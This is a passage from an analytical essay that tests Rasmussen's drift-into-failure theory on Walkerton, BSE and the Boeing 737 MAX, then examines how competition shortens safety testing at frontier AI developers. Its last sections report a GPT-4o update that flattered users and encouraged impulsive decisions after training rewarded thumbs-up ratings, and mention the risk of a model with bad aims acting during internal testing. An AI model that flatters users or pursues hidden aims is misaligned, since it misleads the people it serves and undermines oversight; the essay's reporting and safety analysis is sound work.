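In May 2000, E. coli contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario, a town of 4,800. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The Walkerton Inquiry heard 114 witnesses. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) found that the town's water operators had for years used too little chlorine and written false readings in their records.

Vicente and Christoffersen (2006) used the inquiry's 700-page report to test Rasmussen's framework. They compared its predictions with the causes of the outbreak and reported that they agreed closely.

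| Prediction | What happened at Walkerton |
|---|---|
| Decisions at every level affect safety, not only those of front-line workers | The operators' practices, weak oversight by the town and the province, and provincial budget cuts all contributed |
| Several factors combine to cause an accident | Physical conditions combined with failures by people at each level |
| People get little feedback about how their decisions affect safety | The people involved mostly had no way to see the danger building up |
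| Defences wear down over a long period | Some of the pressures went back 20 years |

Most of these predictions are easy to meet. A long public inquiry into a serious accident will nearly always find several causes at several levels, whether or not work had migrated toward the safety boundary. The prediction about defences wearing down is the most distinctive. To test it properly, someone would need to know how the operators' work changed from year to year and whether it changed faster when pressure rose.

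The province's 1996 cuts to its environment ministry's budget also can't have caused all of the pressures, because some were at work long before. But according to AWARE Simcoe, a local campaign group, O'Connor found that the cuts made the ministry less likely to notice the operators' bad practices and the need for continuous monitors at one of the wells.

Cassano-Piche, Vicente and Jamieson (2009) ran a similar test on BSE (mad cow disease), which spread through British cattle and then to people. They conclude, in a passage reproduced in slides from the outdoor school NOLS, that politicians, chief executives and managers all affect safety, and that threats usually come from mismatches between levels. This supports Rasmussen's view that control runs from legislators down to workers, but it isn't direct evidence of cost and effort gradients. In *Methodological considerations in using AcciMaps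 and the Risk Management Framework*, Waterson and Jenkins describe both studies as mapping the factors that led to an outbreak, which sounds more modest than a test.

BSE is also an awkward case for migration, because ignorance and secrecy can both lead to disaster without it. The European Environment Agency points out that in the late 1980s nobody knew which cattle tissues, if any, were free of infection, or how much exposure might be harmless to people. Scientists therefore did not know where the safety boundary was, which is different from people losing sight of it while they save money. Beck, Kewell and Asenova (2007), in *BSE crisis and food safety regulation*, note that the official inquiry criticised the agriculture ministry for its lack of openness.

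### Studying only the failures

Both studies began with a disaster and looked backwards. Suppose, for illustration, that operators skip chlorine checks in 80% of small towns, whether or not the towns have outbreaks. A researcher who visits a town after an outbreak would then have an 80% chance of finding skipped checks even if Rasmussen's account were wrong. If his account makes that finding certain, it multiplies the odds in his favour by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. The same finding in a second town would bring the combined factor to about 1.56. If operators skipped checks in only 5% of towns without outbreaks, a single finding would multiply the odds by 20.

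People may often adapt their tasks even where no accident follows. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), writes that people in complex organizations adapt their tasks to make them easier or even possible, and that Rasmussen saw this happen "almost invariably". If so, finding adapted tasks after an accident is little evidence of what caused it, because a researcher would have found them anyway.

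Studying more disasters doesn't solve the problem of testing a drift explanation. Woo and Vicente compared Walkerton with North Battleford, another Canadian town where the water made people ill. A town with the same budget cuts and kind of well as Walkerton, but no outbreak, would probably have been more informative.

Rasmussen was trying to explain the movement toward the boundary, and he expected an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour to set off the accident. Many organizations close to the boundary should therefore go years without an accident. A fair test would choose organizations without regard to their accident records, then check whether their practices change under pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw's study came fairly close, since it included workplaces where nobody was hurt, but it counted injuries and couldn't measure shortcuts directly.

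The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends learning from disasters differently in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He separates sufficient causes, which make an outcome inevitable, from necessary causes, without which it wouldn't have happened. A failed barrier is a necessary cause. To prevent the next accident, he argues, people need to know what would have stopped the last one, but they don't need to predict the future. An accident has infinitely many necessary causes (an injured worker could have stayed at home that day), so he recommends concentrating on those that someone can control.

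This argument defends accident investigation well, because an engineer can recommend continuous chlorine monitors without knowing how many towns lack them. But Rasmussen also predicted that behaviour under strong gradients will "very likely" migrate toward the boundary, and lessons from single accidents can't support that prediction.

### Finding the boundary afterwards

Explaining an accident by saying that the organization had crossed the safety boundary is circular if the accident is the only proof of the crossing. Cook and Rasmussen came close to admitting this when they remarked that only accidents locate the boundary unambiguously.

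People can often locate part of the safety boundary in advance. Water engineers knew before the Walkerton outbreak that chlorine kills E. coli, and a simple test would have shown whether the town's water contained enough of it. Rasmussen wanted this kind of work done separately for each type of hazard. He also thought working close to a known limit could be safer than demanding a large margin. A researcher could therefore write down the limit first, measure how close an operation comes to it each month, and see whether the gap shrinks.

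That answers the objection for hazards whose physical causes are understood. It doesn't help with BSE in the late 1980s, when nobody could have written down a limit.

### A story that fits every accident

At an English hospital trust, an estimated 90 people died between 2004 and 2006 after infection with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*. Waterson and Jenkins suggest managers may have normalized the risk of infection. Yet many of those managers told investigators they had known how serious things were and felt powerless to act. The term "normalized" can apparently cover both accepting a risk as normal and being alarmed by it but powerless, which are almost opposite states of mind.

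There are also several explanations of Walkerton. Ali (2004), in *A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario*, read it as "disaster incubation", a long period in which danger builds up unrecognised, and argued that ecological causes deserved more attention. A chapter published by the US National Academies emphasises human error and duplicity. None of these explanations obviously contradicts the inquiry's facts.

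The writer also decides where the story begins. *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a blog post, questions why a study of the Pike River coal mine disaster in New Zealand went back three years and no further. Depending on the starting point, the same mine could look as if it had been drifting or had been dangerous since it opened.

Later reviews give some support to these doubts. Many researchers apply Rasmussen's ideas by drawing an AcciMap, a diagram that places the causes of an accident on levels from government down to equipment. In *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 26 such studies from 2000 to 2015. At least five of them set out to test his predictions. The diagrams showed between 7 and 71 causes, and 15 of the studies gave no details of how the researchers had drawn them. Earlier experiments by Branford found that AcciMap analyses don't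 always identify the right causes or remedies.

Waterson and colleagues partly defend the method. They suggest that strict reliability may not matter, because the diagrams help people explore an accident and persuade others to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. That is a reasonable use, but an AcciMap showing migration is then an interpretation and can't also test the drift explanation. More recently, *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* found methods of this type hard to apply and suggested that they may need re-evaluating for new technologies.

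Still, Rasmussen's version rules some things out. He contrasted migration with a coincidence of independent failures, so an accident in which every defence was sound until the day it happened would count against his explanation. A group of organizations under steady pressure that tightened their practices as often as they loosened them would also count against it.

*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls drift a "mystifying construct" that disregards engineering design and the economic reasons for cutting things fine. Rasmussen's version is less vulnerable to this criticism than the broad idea of drift, because his cost gradient is one such economic reason. In *Drifting into failure*, Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013) also treat the driving forces as something to explain, and compare how well several theories explain them.

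### Who gets excused

"Drift" also sounds as if nobody was steering, so a politician whose decisions are blamed for an accident might welcome a theory in which reasonable people adapt to their circumstances. Mike Harris, Ontario's premier at the time of the outbreak, told the inquiry that his government's cuts had no connection to the deaths, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2002), an outlet very hostile to him. When shown evidence that officials had repeatedly warned his cabinet, he replied that he had been assured the consequences were "manageable".

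Rasmussen's approach tends to add people to the list of those responsible. Without it, the two brothers who ran Walkerton's water system might have taken nearly all the blame. Vicente and Christoffersen put the province's budget cuts on the same causal map as the operators' shortcuts. Explaining why people acted as they did also doesn't settle whether they should be held responsible.

But a map like this can make very different acts look alike. A cabinet decision made after written warnings appears as a contributing factor alongside an operator's habit. To tell whether somebody chose the risk, an investigator has to look at each decision separately.

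### Four checks

Four questions help distinguish drift from choice. None is decisive alone, and the answers can differ for two people involved in the same accident.

| Question | Suggests drift | Suggests choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does a record show someone weighing safety against cost? | Budgets and schedules record the saving without mentioning danger | A memo or minutes set the saving against the danger |
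| Who knew of the danger? | Each person knew a fragment, or believed the risk was negligible | The person who decided had received a specific warning |
| Did successive changes move in one direction? | Many small steps the same way, often by different people | One large step, with a date and an author |
| Do margins recover when pressure falls? | Partly and unevenly, because nobody kept track of what was lost | Quickly, in the places where someone had knowingly cut |

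Written records don't reliably show whether people drifted into danger or knowingly gambled. Ontario privatised water testing in 1996. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, the government clearly recognised that laboratories should report bad results directly to public authorities, but it didn't make this compulsory, partly out of "distaste for regulation". This was a choice, although the inquiry didn't attribute it to saving money. It is less clear whether the budget cuts were a knowing gamble. The inquiry found that the cabinet went ahead after warnings but without assessing the risks, so there was no weighing of risks to record. Even where a record could exist, its absence is weak evidence against a gamble, since people who knowingly gamble have a good reason not to write it down. Records can also make drift look like a gamble. NASA's files were full of signed acceptances of risk, but Vaughan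 still rejected the gambling explanation.

**Knowledge.** The World Socialist Web Site (2001) reports that at least ten ministry documents had warned about the cuts. Brenda Elliott, the environment minister in 1996, testified that she was mostly unaware of these documents. One of them, addressed to senior cabinet officials including Harris, warned that risks to health and the environment might increase if improper actions went undetected. This warning was serious but general, and it didn't identify a town or a well. The warning about laboratories was more specific. AWARE Simcoe describes how a health ministry official's efforts led his minister to ask the environment minister, unsuccessfully, for a regulation.

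O'Connor found that the operators knew they were breaking the rules, but that they thought the untreated water was safe and drank it themselves. An investigator who learned only that they knew about the violation could easily conclude, wrongly, that they also knew about the danger.

One test of a drift explanation is whether successive changes went in the same direction. Between 1985 and 1996, Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval between greasings of its MD-80 tail screws four times and never shortened it. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of four increases in a row would have been 1 in 16. That is evidence against random variation, but it doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't rule out a manager deliberately saving money each time. Someone who compiles a history after a crash will look for changes that loosened safety and may miss those that tightened it.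 At Walkerton, the operators' practices had gone on for years, but identifiable people cut the ministry's budget by almost half in a single step.

**Recovery.** If margins improve when money or time becomes available, pressure was probably part of the cause. Recovery alone doesn't show drift, because a manager who cut the margin deliberately would also respond to lower pressure. Restoring one particular inspection as soon as the budget allows suggests a deliberate cut, since the manager probably remembers giving it up. In Ontario, Harris told the inquiry that his policies had produced an economic boom, yet at the time of the outbreak the province still had no rule requiring laboratories to notify health officials. Such a rule would have cost the government very little, so its dislike of regulation explains the absence better than a shortage of money does.

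Outsiders usually find it hardest to check an organization's records and what its people knew. The public knows what Ontario's cabinet had read because a judge could question the premier, which happened only after seven people had died. If an organization hasn't had an accident, outsiders mostly have to rely on the changes it makes in public, the direction of those changes, and whether it reverses any of them when the pressure eases.

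## The Boeing 737 MAX: schedule pressure in a two-company market

Outsiders can see much of what people at Boeing knew about the dangers of the 737 MAX because congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records after two of the planes crashed within five months. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its dates and quoted emails are therefore more trustworthy than its conclusions.

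### From a new aircraft to an updated one

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Its rival was the Boeing 737, a 1960s design. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

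That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. On 20 July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, including 130 A320neos, and agreed to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing hadn't yet launched. Boeing announced the re-engined model on 30 August with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft, ending Albaugh's plan after about seven months.

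An industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and that putting new engines on an existing one would cost about $3 billion. Boeing was also losing a lot of money on each 787, its newest long-distance aircraft. Reusing the 737 was a reasonable business decision, and Airbus had likewise reused the A320. But the new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the 737 less stable in some conditions, so Boeing's engineers had to compensate.

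### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new version of an aircraft without simulator training, and Boeing made this a design objective for the MAX. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest, the first US customer, promising to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

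In 2013 Boeing engineers wanted to add synthetic airspeed to the 737 MAX. This is a calculated estimate of speed that pilots can use when the normal instruments fail, and the 787 already had it. Managers turned it down because of the cost and because it might lead the FAA to require simulator training. According to an engineer's internal complaint, people raised the idea three times. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks the system might have given the pilots in the first crash a clue that a sensor had failed.

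From 2012 a countdown clock in the senior managers' conference room showed the time left before major milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called it "an excitement generator", but also told investigators that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing also cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator.

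### MCAS, and what the regulator knew

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct the handling problem. When the nose pointed too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It got this angle from one of two external sensors. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

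In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing staff recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA or the airlines.

In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of those who agreed was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. In December 2015 another representative asked whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS, but the design kept its single sensor.

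On 30 March 2016 Leverkuhn and the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials approved the request without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing's engineers didn't repeat their earlier analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

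After a test flight that June, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot countering MCAS could over time end up with the tail badly out of position, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots, the last barrier in its defence in depth, to notice a malfunction and switch off the motor that moved the tail. Yet Boeing had taken MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted training that took about two hours on a computer. Another barrier, an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, didn't work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and didn't tell airlines until after the first crash.

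### Fifty-two aircraft a month

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and Boeing kept raising output at its factory in Renton, near Seattle. The monthly rate rose from 42 aircraft in 2014 to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and Boeing planned 57 for 2019.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton plant, warned Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that workers were exhausted and were "either deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He counted 38 unfinished aircraft outside the factory and recommended stopping the line temporarily. Campbell replied that quality came before schedule. When they met in July, Pierson told him that the military would stop in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Pierson retired early in August, and by September the plant was about 31,000 tasks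 behind.

Pierson's phrase describes migration well, since it leaves open whether people skipped steps knowingly. But investigators traced the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and false sensor readings. Pierson only wonders whether the hurried assembly contributed.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX on its way to Jakarta. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the tail motor. The captain's maintenance log didn't mention this. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

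In early November, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice that did not name MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked.

In December FAA staff estimated that without new software the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. They assumed that 4,800 aircraft would each last 30 years and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which it expected by July 2019.

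The lifetime figure implies a fairly small risk for the months in question. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Around 400 aircraft flying for seven months would accumulate roughly 230 aircraft-years, so at that rate the chance of another crash before the fix would have been about 2%.

The weak part of the estimate was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. Of the two crews that investigators knew had faced it, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. If half of all crews failed, the risk would be 50 times higher and the chance of another crash in those months about 70%. Half was probably too pessimistic, since the FAA had by then reminded pilots of the correct procedure, but the Lion Air flights gave no evidence for a rate as low as one in 100.

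On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the first crash. The FAA grounded the fleet of 387 on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

### What a single rival adds

Boeing had considered replacing the 737 since 2005 and could have taken its time if Airbus had waited. Once Airbus launched the A320neo, airlines could order it while Boeing worked on a new design, and each sale Boeing lost strengthened its only competitor. Both companies might have been safer with more time, but neither could count on the other to slow down, and competition law would probably have stopped them from agreeing to do so.

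Stopping production was also expensive. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, which comes to $624–780 million a month at peak output. About 600 suppliers depended on the line. According to the Seattle Times, some workers asked about a pause to catch up in 2018, but managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

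Still, customers were much less free to leave than Boeing's managers may have feared. Boeing had nearly 4,700 orders for the MAX at the time of the Lion Air crash, and still had 4,559 in June 2020, after two crashes and a 15-month grounding. Airlines had signed contracts, and switching to Airbus would usually have meant waiting years for delivery. The threat of losing customers was real in 2011, when American was choosing, but much weaker by 2016, so a few months' delay to give MCAS a second sensor would probably have lost Boeing very few orders.

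Competition therefore explains the choice to re-engine the 737 better than it explains the single sensor. Boeing wasn't short of money. According to the economist William Lazonick, it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, about six times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. That suggests pressure from shareholders as well as from Airbus. Former employees say Boeing's priorities changed after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, whose chief executive became Boeing's president. He later said he had wanted Boeing "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

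The 787's problems also suggest that a race with Airbus was not the main cause. After battery fires in 2013, US investigators found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight, similar to the failings in the MAX programme. Airbus faced the same rivalry and has had no comparable pair of crashes, although it launched first and could set its own timetable.

Pausing could have made sense on financial grounds alone. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, about 24 times the largest estimate of a month's profit. A one-month pause would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of such a disaster by about four percentage points, or by less if it only delayed deliveries by a month. A manager who thought the chance was one in 10,000 would not have paused on those grounds, even without competition from Airbus.

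### Which steps were drift

The four checks for telling drift from choice give different answers for different parts of the case.

| Step | Reading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the production rate | Drift until mid-2018, then choice | Small steps in one direction, until Pierson's specific warning |
| One sensor and a stronger MCAS | Mostly drift | Different people held different pieces of the danger |
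| Presenting MCAS as part of an older system | Choice | Minutes record the reason |
| Delivering aircraft with a dead alert | Choice | Staff knew, and postponed the repair for three years |
| Keeping the MAX flying after the first crash | Choice by the FAA | Staff had estimated the number of future crashes |

The redesign of MCAS is the clearest example of what Rasmussen described. Teal approved it without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to respond in time. He told investigators that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Each of those facts was known to some of them, but there is no record that any one person put them all together.

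The 2013 minutes are harder to fit into a theory of well-meaning people, because they record a plan to keep a regulator from looking closely. But the plan weighed cost against paperwork and training, not against the chance of a crash, and the employees may well have thought MCAS was harmless. In that case, they knew they were concealing something but not that it was dangerous. Rasmussen warned that control depends on its measuring channel, and Boeing staff were degrading the channel through which the FAA could have seen the danger.

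The courts did not clearly establish whether individual employees were responsible. In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that it had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. PubK Group breaks this down as a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families. According to Inside Defense, Boeing stressed that the case rested on the conduct of two former employees. One was its chief technical pilot for the 737, who in 2017 had talked an airline out of simulator training and boasted of saving the company "a sick amount". A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

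Avoiding simulator training was an objective for the whole programme, and Boeing gave its technical pilots an award in 2016 for their work on it, so blaming two employees is not very convincing.

### Did the margin come back?

Boeing restored the design margin after the crashes, while regulators had grounded the aircraft. Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024) describes a weaker MCAS that takes readings from two sensors, and Boeing said the system would no longer activate repeatedly. In January 2020, still during the grounding, the company also recommended simulator training.

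The factory seems to have recovered much less. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found four bolts missing. Workers at Renton had opened the panel so others could repair rivets, and Boeing had no record of the work. Pierson had warned about this kind of lapse in 2018. By 2024 a long halt in production and a pandemic that cut demand for aircraft had eased the pressure to build quickly for a time, but the habit of following the process had not returned.

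The FAA then capped production at 38 aircraft a month. It has since raised the limit twice, and Boeing hopes to increase production well beyond it.

| Date | 737s a month |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 52, the peak |
| January 2024 | 38, the FAA's cap |
| October 2025 | 42, approved |
| May 2026 | 47, approved |
| 2027 | 52, Boeing's target |
| Long term | 63, with studies of up to 70 |

Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) report the latest approval in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, and CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* gives the 2027 target. Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*, gives the long-term figures and a backlog of 4,870 aircraft, more than eight years' work at 47 a month. The rivalry with Airbus continues, and Boeing is considering more than 63 a month to get closer to Airbus's targets, according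 to Reuters' *Boeing weighs 737 ramp-up to approach Airbus production targets, Air Current reports* (2026).

Boeing has shown some signs of restraint. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, was wary of going to 52 aircraft a month, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*. Output has also taken longer than planned to settle at 47 because wing production lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*, so the slower pace could reflect either patience or a shortage of wings. A new assembly line in Everett (Millikan, 2026, *Boeing’s Everett 737 MAX production line takes off July 6, CEO says*) should also help, since building 52 aircraft on more lines strains each one less. But 52 is the rate Boeing was moving to when Pierson wrote his warning.

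The Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company* records that prosecutors in the criminal case concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July. Relatives of the victims objected that the agreed facts were too limited, and Ryan's *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) set out a longer version. A judge rejected the plea agreement in December.

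In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. Two senators had urged the department not to let Boeing avoid prosecution, OPB (2025) reported. The judge dismissed the case that November. If the threat of prosecution was meant to push Boeing away from the safety boundary, it had weakened by the time production began to rise again.

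### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

A rival's release can put pressure on an AI developer's schedule much as the A320neo did on Boeing's, but the two industries are more alike in how they test. The authorized representatives who checked Boeing's designs worked for Boeing, and 39% of those who answered a company survey in 2016 felt undue pressure. The people who evaluate AI models mostly work for the company that wants to release them. Boeing also changed MCAS after analysing how it could fail, and never repeated the analysis. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tests a nearly finished model, continues training it, and doesn't repeat the tests.

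One large difference, though, is that Boeing couldn't sell the MAX until the FAA had certified it, while no US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release. Certification didn't prevent the crashes, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no violation of the agency's rules. But certification created a record for investigators and gave governments a way to ground every MAX within days.

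Every MAX also had the same MCAS, so the crash in Indonesia was evidence of danger to other MAX flights, including the one that later crashed in Ethiopia. It also meant that one repair could fix the whole fleet. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a failure in one model may be weaker evidence about the next. But a developer that runs a model on its own machines can withdraw it in hours, which makes stopping easier than it was for Boeing.

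The FAA could estimate future MAX crashes because it knew roughly how often sensors fail and how many flights there would be. Its estimate was still badly wrong, as a second crash showed within three months. Anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such failure rates to work from.

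## Competition and release schedules at frontier AI developers

American AI companies set their own launch dates without waiting for a regulator's approval, so competition and deadlines could limit safety work more easily than they did at Boeing. There is good evidence that these pressures have limited safety work for a few launches, but the evidence for the industry as a whole is patchy.

### One week to test GPT-4o

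OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because someone inside the company confirmed the main facts. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted in 2024, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week. The evaluations were the first big test of the company's safety framework. OpenAI invited employees to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous sources said.

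A member of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. He had expected the short schedule, and in April he and the company's leaders agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that the board would have limited time to analyse them.

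OpenAI doesn't seem to have been reckless, since staff expected the model to pass and there was a plan for a bad result. But that plan was to release a different version, which protected the launch date, and the people reviewing the results had to work faster. A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, 87 days after it released the model to the public. According to the system card, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, worked on GPT-4o from early March until late June, about six weeks after the launch. Some of the later work may have concerned features that OpenAI had held back for more testing.

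### How long outside testers get

The time that developers give outside testers is the closest thing to a measurement over several years. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the periods that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so there may be errors. The testers in the table are METR, which measures how well models can work on their own; the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

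| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week |
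| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks and then fell to two weeks, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was short at first and then got shorter. METR got six days with o1-preview two months after OpenAI promised more time for testing, though the promise may have concerned only the company's own tests. Many companies disclose no figures, and different testers need different amounts of time.

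Every period in the table is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for AI developers treats as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving a first version four weeks before launch. With three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one.

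A longer testing period isn't always better. If a company keeps changing a model during a 20-day period, testers may examine something quite different from what the public gets. Boeing had the same problem with MCAS.

By July 2026, some testers said they got days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". If he is right, testers probably complain less in public than they would like to. In the 1980s, shipowners had similar leverage over the bodies that certified their ships.

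The time available for testing before developers use a model internally also matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records a case in which outside tests finished only after the developer's staff were using the model widely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, which would make the launch date too late a deadline for safety tests.

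### What testers told the Financial Times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes the story, citing eight people familiar with the work who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The sources said the company was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

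Eight sources are a lot, but the comparison with GPT-4 is weak. GPT-4 is a single model, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, before ChatGPT made the field commercially competitive. At least one outside group, METR, also had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which is longer than "days" suggests.

The more worrying claims concern how thorough the tests were. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning tests, in which staff train a model further on specialised data, such as biology, to see how much it could help a determined attacker. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training.

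OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation does save time, because a program can do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. But an automated test only checks for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to think of new ones.

### The sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, a failure that short testing doesn't explain. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

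The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Rasmussen found the same pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, where decisions that each seemed reasonable on their own combined to cause the accident.

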